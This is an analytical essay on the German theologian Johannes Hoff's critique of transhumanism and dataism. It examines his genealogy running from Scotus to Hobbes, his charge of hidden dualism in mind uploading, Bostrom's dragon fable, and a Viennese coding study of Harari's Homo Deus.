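# Johannes Hoff's theological critique of transhumanism and dataism

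## Who is Johannes Hoff, and what does he think transhumanism is?

Johannes Hoff (born 1962) is a German Catholic theologian and professor of dogmatic theology at the University of Innsbruck in Austria. Since 2017 he has written and lectured against transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits such as illness, ageing and death through technology. In his main book on the subject, *Verteidigung des Heiligen* ("Defence of the Holy", 2021), he argues that transhumanists have a false picture of the human person, inherited from late medieval theology through modern science and economics. He also thinks that the fear of a superintelligence, a machine far cleverer than any human, hides the nearer danger that people are adapting their thinking to the way machines process data.

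### Career and influences

Hoff worked in other fields before he turned to digital technology. The University of Innsbruck's list of his works goes back to the German debate on brain death in the early 1990s. In 1994, he and Jürgen in der Schmitten edited a volume against the rule that a person is dead once the brain has failed. They held that such patients are still dying. He published a book on theology after the French philosophers Michel Foucault and Jacques Derrida in 1999, and two on the fifteenth-century cardinal and philosopher Nicholas of Cusa in 2007 and 2013.

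Hoff first taught at Tübingen. According to the European Forum Alpbach, he moved to Lampeter in Wales in 2007 and took up a chair at Heythrop College, London, in 2013. He started his post at Innsbruck on 1 September 2020, according to the University of Innsbruck's *Personal Information of Johannes Hoff*, and one of his stated aims there is to acquaint German-speaking students with the English-language theology of the past thirty years. His 2021 book, which he calls a polemic, marks his return to German-speaking academia after some twelve years among English-speaking colleagues.

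Three thinkers matter most for what follows. From Cusa, Hoff takes the idea of learned ignorance, a precise knowledge of why something (God, or the human being) cannot be fully defined. From the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020), he takes the phrase "symbolic misery", meaning the loss of shared symbols and practices that give people's desires direction. Hoff's history of transhumanism, including its most vulnerable step, draws a good deal on the English theologian John Milbank, the leading figure of Radical Orthodoxy, a school that traces secular modernity to a mistake in medieval theology.

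### Transhumanism and the singularity

The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957. An organised movement took shape in 1998, when the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. The Viennese philosopher Mona Singer (2020), in *Was vom Transhumanismus übrigbleibt*, summarises its programme as the rational use of science and technology to extend the maximum lifespan, raise intelligence, and improve people physically and mentally. Transhumanists see themselves as the heirs of humanism, which relied on education and culture to improve people. They would also apply medicine and engineering directly to the body.

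In *Faster, Higher, Further, Smarter* (2026), Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, a German philosopher who defends a version of transhumanism, distinguishes a "classic" kind, which has prominent champions in Silicon Valley, from several alternatives. Hoff writes almost entirely about the Silicon Valley kind.

That wing also predicts the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence far outgrows human intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who later joined Google, made the prediction famous and set the date at 2045. Hoff describes the singularity as a mythical supercomputer that is supposed to displace human intelligence. This description is blunter than Kurzweil's forecast, in which people merge with their machines.

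### The texts, from 2017 to 2026

Hoff entered the public debate as a signatory of a manifesto published in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, a Swiss daily, in June 2017. The University of Vienna's record of *Wider den Transhumanismus* (Franck, Spiekermann and colleagues, 2017) lists six names: Georg Franck, Sarah Spiekermann, Peter Hampson, Charles Ess, Hoff and Mark Coeckelbergh. (Hoff's own list leaves out Franck.) Their fields include architecture, psychology, business informatics, philosophy and theology. Spiekermann, who is married to Hoff, quotes the manifesto's definition of transhumanism in the September 2017 article *Combating Transhumanism*: "a negative perspective on human nature coupled with a techno-scientific vision" of improvement. The signatories add that it involves a superstitious faith in science as saviour and a contempt for human fragility, mortality and feeling.

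Singer reports that the signatories borrow the opening of the *Communist Manifesto* to warn of a spectre whose priests have already occupied laboratories, universities, corporations and political institutions. They accuse transhumanists of reducing reality to information and people to information objects, and they reject artificial intelligence as a new standard of rationality. Singer, who also criticizes transhumanism, thinks they partly missed their target. She replies that the movement has been concerned from the beginning with technically altering human bodies, not with AI or robots, and that it has a eugenic side its supporters call liberal. That is fair for much of the movement, though hardly for Kurzweil or the roboticist Hans Moravec, who both wrote about transferring minds to computers. Her deeper objection is that appealing to what being human "fundamentally" is cannot stop anyone,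 because transhumanists answer that overcoming biological limits is human nature.

Hoff largely accepts that second point in his next text, *Transhumanismus als Symptom symbolischer Verelendung* ("Transhumanism as a symptom of symbolic misery"), an essay of about thirty pages. In it he refuses to defend a fixed human nature against technology. The essay dates from 2020. Hoff last checked its web sources that April, and the Innsbruck list records it as submitted for a De Gruyter volume of the same year. He must have drafted parts earlier, since he still describes Joichi Ito as head of the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a post Ito gave up in September 2019.

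The 2021 book corrects the detail about Ito. Its first part keeps the essay's title and expands the essay to about 300 pages, restating its theses, in places word for word. The second part is about spirituality and Christian doctrine.

Since then Hoff has continued the argument in lectures, which the University of Innsbruck's *Johannes Hoff's Further Activities* lists up to 2026. In April 2024 he spoke in Salzburg on transhumanism as a popular form of a modern religion of science. His February 2025 keynote in Innsbruck was titled "Transhumanism as Symptom of an Insane Society". Idolatry, a side theme in the essay, now appears in several lecture titles. The entries for 2026 include a lecture in Rome on a trinitarian anthropology of technology and one for the Vienna University of Economics and Business on "The Palantir as magic object and the mystery of evil". A palantír is a seeing-stone in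 Tolkien, and Palantir is an American data-analysis company that Hoff had already criticised in 2020. He also runs a research project with Enrico Grube on embodiment in theological anthropology, funded until February 2028.

### Two theses

In 2001 the philosopher Jürgen Habermas could still dismiss transhumanists as a handful of freaked-out intellectuals. Hoff thinks no better of their philosophy, but he is puzzled by their success. In a long note at the start of the book, he chooses to ask how such people came to be regarded as visionaries and to dominate the research agenda of their time, rather than whether their theories are well founded and coherent. He treats transhumanism as the decadent end of a long development, while others see it as the start of a new one.

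Hoff's first thesis follows from the difficulty of defining transhumanism. He describes it as a countercultural movement in the liberal tradition that matters because people in technology and business approve of it. More specifically, he calls it the ideological superstructure of an economic agenda, driven by very large companies, that undermines the social, political and cultural achievements of civilisation. "Superstructure" is Marx's word for the ideas that grow out of an economic order and make it look justified.

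Ito argues that societies have for decades equated progress with unrestrained exponential growth, and that Silicon Valley's giants now market this belief as a new religion with the singularity as its guiding star. Hoff adds that the singularity can guide people even if they don't believe the great machine will arrive. It works like a crude version of what Kantians call a regulative idea, an ideal that guides inquiry even though no one ever meets it in experience. It lets investors combine faith in science and growth with enthusiasm for computing power. Money then goes to whatever seems to lead towards it, at the expense of research that fits the picture less well.

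Hoff's thesis seems plausible within limits. Kurzweil's post at Google is suggestive, and Spiekermann points to the Singularity University in Silicon Valley, which trains entrepreneurs, and to the computing and drug companies that would profit from implants, sensors and enhancement pills. But the fact that these companies would profit from the idea doesn't show that they spread it, and governments play a larger part in Singer's history than in Hoff's account. The word "cyborg" comes from a 1960 lecture on adapting astronauts' bodies to space, and in 2001 the US National Science Foundation and Commerce Department launched an initiative to improve human performance, with military support and national competitiveness in mind. If Sorgner is right about the variety of transhumanisms, the thesis also describes one wing of the movement better than the whole.

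Hoff's second thesis is that transhumanism distracts from the real challenges of the digital revolution because its idea of technology is out of date. As Hoff reads them, transhumanists imagine a person who is independent of their tools, and then ask whether the person or the tool will be master. He thinks tools change what their users do and want. Someone who writes love letters electronically, for example, can send them much faster than by mail coach, but ends up with an overflowing inbox and no time for love. Hoff therefore insists on studying biology, technology and culture together, and he accuses transhumanists of neglecting culture. A theory of tools cannot settle by itself whether superintelligence is a distraction, because that depends on evidence about machines.

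### From the Franciscans to the economists

Hoff explains how people came to overlook culture through a genealogy, a history of how an assumption arose and came to seem obvious, which he begins in the Middle Ages. The Dominican theologian Thomas Aquinas could still compare God's grace with the blankets and weapons that people need to survive, so rites and sacraments belonged to the ordinary equipment of human life. Late medieval Franciscans then demanded a clear line between the natural and the supernatural. According to Hoff, this allowed scholars to study society in terms of nature and technique alone and leave symbols, stories and rituals to the preachers. Hoff doesn't name these Franciscans in the essay, but in the preface to the book he names John Duns Scotus (died 1308) and William of Ockham (died 1347) and speaks of a "metaphysical rebellion" (*metaphysische Rebellion*).

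In Hoff's account, once religion had become a separate sphere of life, reformers could pursue salvation by technical means. Francis Bacon (1561–1626) represents this step because he believed that knowledge is power and that subduing nature would bring a better life.

Bacon's former secretary Thomas Hobbes developed a matching picture of human beings. Aristotle had taught that people are political animals who by nature live in community. Hobbes wanted a theory of society that would fit Galileo's physics, and in *Leviathan* (1651) he started from isolated individuals, each concerned above all with survival. Hoff sees the influence of late medieval nominalism here, the doctrine that only individual things are real and general terms are just names. Hobbes's individuals cannot count on one another's cooperation, so a sovereign has to impose order from outside. Hobbes compared the sovereign's laws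 to hedges, which keep travellers on the path but otherwise leave them free to walk where they like.

In Hoff's account, economists inherited the view of people as atoms. He exempts Adam Smith, whose view of people he considers more realistic, and places the decline after David Ricardo's death in 1823. Twentieth-century neoclassical economics, above all the Chicago School, treats a person as a maximiser of utility because this lets economists calculate predictions. Hoff's best historical point may be that a false model can come true. Drawing on the management scholar Sumantra Ghoshal, he argues that business education trained managers to behave as the model assumed and destroyed good practice in the process.

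Transhumanism is a short step from this view. If people are isolated choosers and culture is a by-product, every new technology looks like an option that each person may take or leave. Hoff thinks transhumanists have absorbed this picture more deeply than anyone else. He calls the internet a "Leviathan 4.0", in which program code now does what the hedges did.

Hoff and transhumanists agree on much of this history. Transhumanists claim humanism and the Enlightenment as their true heritage, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, and Bostrom counts Bacon among the forerunners in his history of the movement, which Singer discusses. Hoff and Bostrom therefore agree that Bacon belongs in this history but disagree about whether his influence was good. The difficulties with this history concern the period before Bacon.

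### The dispute over Scotus

Specialists on Scotus have long objected to the role that Milbank's school gives him. The dispute is about univocity, Scotus's doctrine that the word "being" has the same meaning when applied to God and to creatures. Milbank and his allies think this doctrine places God and the world on a single scale, with God as merely the largest item, and so opens up a realm of nature that people can understand without God. The historian of philosophy Richard Cross answered in a 2001 article, *Where Angels Fear to Tread*, that univocity is a theory about concepts. Scotus needed a common concept so that arguments from creatures to God would not depend on using a word in two senses, and he denied that God and creatures share any common reality. The Franciscan theologian Daniel Horan built on Cross in *Postmodernity and Univocity* (2014), arguing that Radical Orthodox authors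 had passed a "Scotus story" from one to the next with too little study of Scotus himself.

Hoff is open to some of this criticism. The essay's argument concerns the line between nature and the supernatural and does not mention univocity. But Hoff cites Milbank and the philosopher Charles Taylor for that line, and his bibliography contains nothing by Scotus or Ockham. The book spends more than forty pages on the genealogy, but its preface describes Kant, Schleiermacher, Frege, Adorno and Habermas all as late medieval Scotists, and a label that broad explains little about any of them. The two Franciscans are also hard to group together, because Scotus held that things of one kind share a real common nature and Ockham attacked him for it. The nominalism that Hoff finds behind Hobbes's atoms is therefore a doctrine Scotus opposed.

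Even an accurate history of transhumanist ideas would not settle whether they are true, since a true belief can have dubious origins, as chemistry did in alchemy. Hoff sometimes writes as if origins were enough to discredit a belief, for instance when he says that transhumanists exaggerate the "basic errors" (*Grundirrtümer*) of medieval scholasticism. Showing that they are errors takes a separate argument, and he offers one about the body and the mind. Hoff also observes that transhumanist scenarios leave even doubtful readers in a kind of shock, because the scenarios seem only to draw the final conclusions from what enlightened science has taught for centuries. The history can at least weaken that impression. If the picture of the isolated, calculating individual took shape through particular decisions, and rival pictures were available at the time, then science does not oblige anyone to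 accept it.

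## Why does Hoff say transhumanism gets the human person wrong?

Hoff's argument about the human person starts with tools. He thinks transhumanists wrongly picture the person as independent of tools, and that their other mistakes follow from this. He replaces their picture with a triangle of biology, technology and culture.

### Biology, technology and culture

The triangle is based on the work of the French palaeoanthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan (1911–1986). Hoff follows Leroi-Gourhan in arguing that the invention of artefacts drove the extraordinary growth of the human brain, rather than the other way round. On this view, human beings have never existed without tools. People who used artefacts also had to cooperate, and so developed ways of living together that outlasted any one generation.

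The archaeological record supports part of this. The stone tools found at Lomekwi in Kenya are about 3.3 million years old, older than any known fossil of the genus *Homo*. But this order doesn't prove that tools caused brains to grow. Some anthropologists give more weight to diet or to the demands of life in large groups, and bigger brains presumably led to better tools. Hoff also compares people, nature and technology to the cock, the hen and the egg, which fits the evidence better than simply reversing the order of humans and technology. He needs only this comparison for his argument, because it rules out a human nature that existed before technology.

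Hoff uses the word "prosthesis" for any artefact that extends human powers and thereby changes what people perceive and want. Writing, statues, rituals and fictions all count. In his example of the love letter, the writer follows a biological instinct and uses a technique that engineers can make ever more efficient. Hoff uses the example of an overflowing inbox to argue that more than instinct and technique is involved. If they were all that mattered, faster post would simply serve love better.

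Hoff uses his spectacles as an example. He notices them only when they are dirty, and his laptop only when the battery is empty. A prosthesis in use merges with the lived body (*Leib*), the body through which a person experiences the world, as opposed to the body that a doctor measures. The wearer then looks through the glasses rather than at them. Because people stop noticing the device, they also stop noticing the changes it makes. A smartphone creates wishes in its owner before the owner has thought about what to do with it. Evolution did not programme those wishes, and the owner did not decide to have them.

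The lived body is open to such influence because it responds before it reflects. A baby smiles back when someone smiles at it. When a person leaves, the baby feels that something is missing and takes comfort in an object the person left behind. Hoff thinks adults never stop living this way. In *Can Scientific Agnosticism Be Rational?* (2024), he adds the example of a wooden statue of the Virgin Mary that moves a Tyrolean farmer to a pious act every morning. Hoff compares the statue to chatbots, which in his view have no intentions but can still steer a user's decisions in ways nobody planned.

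The inbox is the weaker example. Perhaps each sender wants only what letter-writers always wanted, and inboxes fill up because everyone writes at once. An economist could explain that without any new motive. The phone is a better example, though a critic might call the urge to check it an old desire for company with a new object. Hoff could answer that a desire has to find an object before it moves anyone to act, and that the object then shapes how people spend their day. He does not conclude that devices control people. The same artefact can strengthen or damage autonomy, depending on the social and cultural setting. Hoff values autonomy, but he thinks people have to cultivate it rather than simply being born with it.

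### The charge of hidden dualism

René Descartes (1596–1650) divided the person into a thinking mind and a physical body. Most transhumanists don't believe in souls and would call themselves monists, meaning that they recognise only one basic kind of thing. Hoff expects this answer and argues that Descartes's division survives anyway, above all in Kurzweil and Moravec:

1. The mind is software, because thinking is the processing of information.
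2. Software can run on any suitable hardware.
3. The living body is therefore a replaceable carrier, and a less error-prone machine could take its place.
4. So the real person is something other than the body. This is Descartes's split, in a theory that calls itself monist.

Hoff calls the transhumanist view of the person "hyper-dualist" because even Descartes gave the thinking self a capacity for feeling that tied it to its body. He thinks this split between mind and body also explains why transhumanists see emotion and fragility as defects in the mind's carrier.

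The first two steps come from functionalism, the theory that defines a mental state by what it does, so that different materials could realise it. A functionalist can accept the first three steps and reject the fourth, because being able to run on many materials is different from existing apart from matter. A pianist and a brass band can play the same waltz, but neither can play it without instruments. Descartes thought the soul could exist without any body, whereas software needs physical material to run on.

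The replacement could have a body, too. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines a computer that reproduces the input and output of every neuron, and of the brain's other parts where they matter. He connects it to artificial eyes, ears and limbs in a physical or virtual environment. To judge whether such a system would be conscious, he imagines replacing a patient's neurons one at a time with circuits that do exactly the same job. The patient behaves as before and still says she is conscious. If her consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would have made the difference between a full inner life and none. If it faded slowly, she would be losing her experience while sincerely reporting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both hard to believe and concludes that she would stay conscious. The argument assumes that a computer can reproduce what neurons do, which he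 admits is a substantial claim.

In 2024 Hoff named Chalmers, together with Daniel Dennett, as an example of people who project computer metaphors onto human intelligence. This is a little unfair, because Chalmers thinks that someone could know everything about the brain's structure and still not know what it is like to see red. Hoff has a similar complaint when he writes that "thinking" which felt like nothing would be about something only in a figurative sense. They disagree about whether feeling needs a living body. Chalmers grants that nobody knows how silicon could be conscious, but he thinks it is just as mysterious how neurons could be. Hoff's essay has no good answer to this. He appeals to research on how much the living body contributes to human thought, but that can't show that nothing else could make the same contribution.

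The charge is stronger when applied to survival. Kurzweil and Moravec foresee people moving into machines, which goes further than building machines that think. Suppose a scan copies Dave into a computer and leaves his body unharmed. Chalmers calls the original BioDave and the copy DigiDave. It seems natural to say that BioDave is Dave, so it is hard to see why killing BioDave would turn DigiDave into Dave. Chalmers leans towards thinking that Dave could survive such a procedure, but he would hesitate to undergo it himself.

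Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading can preserve a person only if the person *is* information, as a novel is. Uploading sends information, much as a fax machine sends what is on a page and leaves the paper behind. A novel can survive this because any copy is as good as any other, but a painting can't, because it is one particular object and even a perfect duplicate is only a copy. Chalmers tries to avoid this requirement by starting with gradual replacement of the brain, which Dave seems to survive, and then speeding it up until the whole brain is replaced at once. Goldwater replies that replacing parts inside a skull isn't uploading at any speed, because nothing leaves the skull.

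A transhumanist who hopes to survive through a brain scan therefore has to say that a person is a pattern that many bodies could carry, even at the same time. To that extent, Hoff is right that the theory separates the person from the body. But this separation differs from Descartes's, because Descartes thought of the soul as one particular thing that nobody could copy. Hoff's criticism also doesn't apply to functionalists who claim only that a machine could think, or to transhumanists who want a longer and healthier life in the body they have.

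### Against a fixed human nature

Hoff rejects uploading, but he also rejects bioconservatism, which seeks to protect the natural human body from engineers. He has in mind Habermas, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and the philosopher Michael Sandel. He agrees with Sandel and Habermas that choosing children's genes as consumers would weaken people's sense that life is not entirely at their disposal, but he disagrees that the remedy is to put part of human nature off limits to technology.

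Hoff takes his first objection from the philosopher Tamar Sharon. He says that Kurzweil and Bostrom, like Fukuyama and Habermas, assume they can define the autonomous human being without mentioning artefacts. Kurzweil and Bostrom hope that technology will give this being new freedoms, while Fukuyama and Habermas fear that technology will destroy its nature.

The second objection is that bioconservatives confuse an experience with a natural fact. A biology student may be able to prove that all human beings are mortal without understanding that she herself will die. Often people understand this only when someone they love dies. Protecting the human genome would keep human beings mortal, but it would not help the student understand her own mortality.

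Habermas's stronger argument is that people who reason with each other sincerely must treat each other as the undivided authors of their own lives, and so must not see one another as the product of someone else's programming. Hoff replies that this norm doesn't follow from the mere fact that people argue. In his view, it convinces people whose experience has taught them to value what it protects, and someone who shrugs off vulnerability needs a story like Kierkegaard's or Dostoevsky's more than a proof. Hoff may be right about how people come to accept a norm, but Habermas's worry remains, because a daughter could resent parents who had chosen her temperament whether or not human nature is fixed. Another difficulty for Hoff is that he can't reject an alteration for being unnatural, and has to judge each one by how it affects people's lives.

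Hoff finds better allies among posthumanists, though he admits the name is confusing. Sharon (2012) notes in *A Cartography of the Posthuman* that writers agree on little about the posthuman except that new biotechnologies affect what it means to be human. According to Braidotti (2020), posthumanism in philosophy combines criticism of the ideal of "Man" as the representative of all humanity with criticism of the ranking of species that puts humans at the top.

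Following Sharon's later work, Hoff distinguishes radical from methodological posthumanists. Radicals such as Donna Haraway argue that because science has failed to define the human being, the line between human and non-human no longer holds, and that old hierarchies, such as the one between men and women, will fall with it. Hoff asks whether anyone needs a scientific definition to tell a human being from an ivy bush or an electric toaster. Methodological posthumanists study people and their tools together and leave the definition open only for the purposes of research. Hoff takes from them the triangle's way of working and the view that nobody can define human nature by listing biological facts.

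The two camps are less distinct than this suggests. In *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, Herbrechter (2026) defends an approach that owes much to deconstruction, as Hoff's early work did. Its supporters question the humanist idea of "the human" without wanting to overcome human beings. Herbrechter describes it as continuing twentieth-century "negative anthropology", the attempt to think about human beings without a positive definition, which is very similar to what Hoff wants.

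Hoff still ranks beings, however. In the 2024 article he draws on Karen Barad, a philosopher of physics, who argues that what counts as subject or object is settled only when things meet. Hoff accepts this, but objects when Barad writes as if matter could negotiate. He keeps Aristotle's distinction between lifeless things, living things, animals and thinking animals. A word like "love" can apply to both a dog and a wife with related but different meanings, so he remarks that it would be a mistake to say without irony that a man's wife loves him as his dog does.

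### Fragility and the dragon

Hoff compares prostheses to babies' dummies, because people come to depend on them. Human beings have always lived with prostheses, so they have always been vulnerable through them. No new device can end this vulnerability, since each enhancement brings its own weak points. Coeckelbergh (2011), in *Vulnerable Cyborgs*, had already argued that even people who left their biological bodies behind would still need some kind of body. They would face digital forms of disease and death, and because they would still depend on others, they could still be harmed psychologically and socially.

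Hoff's second claim is that what makes people lovable cannot be separated from what makes them look fragile. He adds that vulnerability is not a good that anyone should seek. In Christian terms, it is a consequence of the Fall. In his unusual reading of that story, Adam fell because he believed he could insure himself against vulnerability, and the builders of the Tower of Babel made the same mistake. Hoff quotes the performance artist Christoph Schlingensief, a former altar boy, who said that whoever shows his wound will be healed.

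Bostrom's "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" (2005) directly challenges anyone who sees value in human limits. A dragon, which stands for ageing, demands ten thousand people to eat every day. The kingdom builds a railway to deliver them, priests console the victims, and a royal adviser explains that a finite life is a blessing. When engineers finally kill the dragon with a missile, the king grieves for everyone who died because his people started so late. Bostrom argues that people who think an evil is unbeatable find reasons to value it, and that those reasons lead to avoidable deaths once a cure becomes possible.

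Hoff doesn't go as far as the royal adviser, who calls fragility a blessing. But his first claim, that technology creates new vulnerabilities, is not enough for his argument, because it doesn't show whether the total risk has risen or fallen. The smallpox vaccine killed one or two of every million people who received it for the first time, and it made whole populations dependent on its manufacturers. It also ended a disease that had killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century alone.

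Hoff grants that child mortality and extreme poverty have fallen rapidly, but answers that people don't live in a world of statistics. He argues that progress lasts only when people make it their own through shared memories and stories. Measles partly supports his point, because parents who have never seen the disease can easily forget why the vaccine matters. This is a reason to keep telling the story of the vaccine, but it doesn't cast doubt on the vaccine itself.

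The claim about love has a similar gap. Perhaps a person with nothing to lose could neither love nor be lovable. But someone who lived in good health for three hundred years could still lose a friend or fail at something important, and nobody is lovable because of dementia. Hoff has a good argument against wanting to be invulnerable, but it is a weak argument against curing ageing. Bostrom's villagers can still be hurt in accidents after the dragon dies. If vulnerability is not good in itself, anyone who wants to leave a curable form of it untreated should give the people suffering from it a reason.

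### The image of God

Christian critics of transhumanism often appeal to the "Christian image of the human being". Hoff is wary of the phrase because Western theologians have borrowed much of that image from secular humanism. In the Bible, God creates human beings in his image but forbids them to make images of him. If nobody can picture God, there can be no finished picture of human beings made in his likeness. According to Hoff, Augustine (354–430) already concluded that a person is not a ready-made image of the Trinity and has to become one.

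The Dominican Meister Eckhart (c. 1260–1328) coined the German word *Bildung*, which now means education, from *Bild*, "image". He used it to mean becoming an image of God, and he taught that people do this by letting go of all images and forms. Hoff calls one section of his book "Bildung als Entbildung", roughly "formation as un-forming". On this view, any picture of the human being is only a provisional metaphor that guides people towards something they can't depict. By this standard transhumanists commit idolatry, because they fix on one picture, the autonomous performer, and want to rebuild people to match it.

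Transhumanists might reply that they also believe human beings are unfinished, but they differ from Eckhart over who sets the goal. Engineers have to specify what they want to build, while Eckhart's believer gives up specifying what to become.

Hoff holds that nobody can define the human being, yet he also says that transhumanism gets it wrong. He defends this with the idea of learned ignorance, which he takes from Cusa and compares in the essay with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. Physicists cannot give a particle a sharp position and a sharp momentum at once, but they can calculate the limit exactly. In the same way, Hoff says, we know that humanity is more than a biological species or a network of brains, and that people are not by nature selfish calculators. Beyond these denials there are stories, many of them in the Bible, that illustrate what being human means. The comparison makes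 his position look stronger than it is, since physicists can test their limit by experiment, while each of Hoff's denials needs its own argument. But the logic is sound, because one can know that an answer is wrong without having the right one.

In the 2024 article Hoff extends learned ignorance to science as a whole. Engineers understand the architecture of a deep-learning system but can't fully say how the trained system solves a problem. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins without showing how it reaches its predictions. Hoff concludes that scientists can no longer rely on proven rules alone and must also trust people who have the judgement to see where such tools fail. He now prefers Niels Bohr to Heisenberg. He reads Bohr as saying that indeterminacy belongs to the phenomena themselves and is more than a limit on what physicists can know. This fits Hoff's idea of the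 human being better, because he thinks people really are open to surprises.

Hoff thinks a scientist cannot reasonably leave the question of God open, which is the issue raised in the article's title. He argues that people cannot help organising their world around some ultimate principle, and that those who refuse to admit this end up with an idol, such as the belief in unchanging laws of nature. He had already said in the essay that methodological posthumanists hesitate to adopt learned ignorance because they would have to give up their methodological atheism.

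This is the least convincing part of his case. Physicists revise their laws when the evidence goes against them, and people don't usually treat idols that way. Even if everyone did have an ultimate commitment, it would not follow that Christians have the right one. Herbrechter's negative anthropology also leaves the human being undefined, but it does so without bringing in God. For those who share it, theology adds an explanation of why human beings can't be defined, which is that they are images of a God who can't be defined either.

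## What is wrong with dataism, and is superintelligence the real danger?

Dataism is the view that everything consists of data flows and that a thing's value depends on what it contributes to data processing. The columnist David Brooks used the word in 2013, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari made it famous in *Homo Deus* (Hebrew 2015, English 2016). Hoff thinks the habit of mind behind dataism is centuries old, and he blames it for the change in human thinking that worries him more than superintelligence does.

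### Harari's data religion

Harari traces dataism to biology and computer science. Since Darwin, biologists have come to see organisms as biochemical algorithms, meaning sets of steps for reaching decisions. Since Alan Turing, computer scientists have learned to build electronic algorithms. Dataists conclude that the same mathematical laws apply to both, so they can treat a Beethoven symphony, a stock-market bubble and a flu virus as three patterns of data flow, and humanity as one large processing system with individual people as its chips. On this view, human experience is valuable only for processing data, and it may become a burden once something else processes data better.

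Harari also separates intelligence, the ability to solve problems, from consciousness, the ability to feel things such as pain and joy. In the past only conscious beings could drive a taxi or diagnose an illness, so nobody had to choose between intelligence and consciousness. A taxi driver can enjoy music on the way, but the transport system only needs to get passengers across town safely and cheaply. Harari therefore thinks armies and companies will pay for intelligence and do without consciousness.

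He ends the book by asking whether organisms are really just algorithms, whether intelligence or consciousness is worth more, and what will happen to society when unconscious algorithms know people better than they know themselves. Shortly before, he suggests that dataism may rest on a misunderstanding of life but could still conquer the world, as other creeds have done despite their factual mistakes. This is very close to Hoff's point that economists' false model of people came true once managers had learned to behave as it assumed.

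Hoff has not discussed the parallel. In his 2020 essay he uses the phrase *homo deus* for modern people who think themselves gods and live inside a machine nobody steers, but he doesn't name Harari. In *Can Scientific Agnosticism Be Rational?* he mentions Harari as a transhumanist opinion leader with a "dataist mind-set" but doesn't discuss his arguments.

### The Vienna analysis

A fuller criticism comes from the Vienna University of Economics and Business, where Esther Görnemann and Heval Cokyasar led a team of five that analysed *Homo Deus*. Spiekermann (2022), in *Why Harari might not be the best political advisor you can pick*, presented the results. The team collected 268 passages about algorithms, artificial intelligence and other computer technology (286 according to Spiekermann's slides). Four coders judged whether Harari merely reports a transhumanist idea or shares it, and whether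 his tone is positive, neutral or negative. These are the figures from the slides, with the negative share for the first theme added from Spiekermann's later account:

| Theme | Claims | Harari shares the idea | Neutral tone | Sceptical or negative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People are algorithms, and poor ones | 118 | 75% | 87% | 8% |
| Technology is godlike or magical | 60 | 92% | 70% | 18% |
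| People ought to enhance themselves | 40 | 80% | 75% | 5% |
| Nobody can stop this future | 63 | 81% | 64% | 33% |

Spiekermann later put the share on enhancement at 75 per cent. She concludes that Harari clearly supports the transhumanist story and never questions it or offers an alternative, and that his neutral tone about contempt for human beings is itself a moral failing.

The claim that Harari nowhere questions the story is wrong. Besides his closing questions, he calls a critical examination of dataism the most urgent political and economic project of the century, and perhaps its greatest scientific challenge. He presents his scenarios as possibilities rather than prophecies, and invites readers who dislike them to act so that they don't come true. The team's own figures are also hard to reconcile with the claim, since the coders found a negative tone in a third of the passages about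 inevitability.

The coding method helps to explain the mistake. Harari often explains a doctrine in the voice of its believers, so a coder who takes one passage at a time can easily mistake his summary of the doctrine for his own view. A warning that applies to the whole book counts as one passage among hundreds. Spiekermann reports 80 per cent reliability between coders, which may be less impressive than it sounds. If the figure means plain agreement, two coders who assigned tones for the first theme at random, in the proportions found, would agree about 77 per cent of the time.

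The team's reading of Harari does have some basis. He says early on that biologists have firmly concluded that a human being is an algorithm, and he doesn't ask whether this is true until the end. A reader could easily remember the doctrine and forget the doubts. Even so, "transhumanist opinion leader" was an odd description by 2024. Harari had signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and in *Nexus* (2024) he attacked the belief that more information brings people closer to the truth.

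### Hoff's longer history of dataism

For Hoff, dataism begins with a theory of knowledge. In the 2024 article he calls the metaphysics of Galileo and John Locke "dataist", and says that Ockham's nominalism prepared the way for it. He relies on the philosopher Edmund Husserl, who argued in 1936 that Galileo's successors had replaced the world of experience with measurable quantities. They supposed that the mind receives elementary sensations and computes a world from them. According to Husserl, nobody experiences these sensations, and philosophers assumed they existed because they fitted the mathematics.

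In *The Gift of Intelligence and the Sacramentality of Real Presence*, Hoff (2024) connects this metaphysics with the printing revolution and says it ended in the thesis that human cognition is a kind of pattern extraction. In *Enlightenment Now!*, Hoff (2024) traces today's computer model of the mind to functionalism and finds an early form of it in Immanuel Kant's account of cognition. He wants to keep Kant's call for people to grow up and think for themselves, but not Kant's theory of how they think.

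An example Hoff takes from Aquinas shows most clearly what he believes dataists miss. Modern scientists explain causes by starting with particles that behave like billiard balls, whereas Aquinas started with teaching and healing. A teacher can make sure that a student hears Pythagoras' theorem, but she can't make him understand it.

In 1948 the engineer Claude Shannon gave information a technical definition that deliberately leaves out understanding. He measured the information in a message by its improbability, so that a message with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits. Suppose a patient has an even chance of hearing "benign" or "malignant". Either word carries exactly one bit, although one of them may change her life. Spiekermann points out that scholars in the humanities use "information" to mean what somebody has understood. A dataist who says that life is information processing has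 to explain how information in this sense arises from information in Shannon's sense. Some philosophers think they can explain this, but Shannon's formula doesn't provide the explanation.

Hoff uses the word "dataism" broadly enough to cover both Galileo's method and Harari's doctrine about value. Galileo left colours and tastes out of physics, but he didn't conclude that a symphony is worth only the data it moves. A physicist can accept Galileo's method and still find Harari's data religion absurd, as most presumably do. Hoff's criticism of the method therefore doesn't apply to the doctrine, which needs a separate objection.

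Hoff's argument from current AI is also weaker than he thinks. He says that because machines can now take over pattern extraction, we should remember that human intelligence is something different. But their success could equally suggest that pattern extraction explains more of human intelligence than expected. To decide between these readings, he has to say how human intelligence differs from pattern extraction.

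### Lived intelligence

Hoff uses the term lived intelligence (*gelebte Intelligenz*) for thinking that a person feels, does with a body, and pursues because something matters. In the essay he describes its driving force as eros, the desire that makes one idea seem worth following before the thinker knows where it leads. In *Zur Wiederentdeckung des Heiligen* ("On rediscovering the holy"), Hoff (2022) contrasts lived intelligence with "probabilistic calculators" and says that people have to cultivate it.

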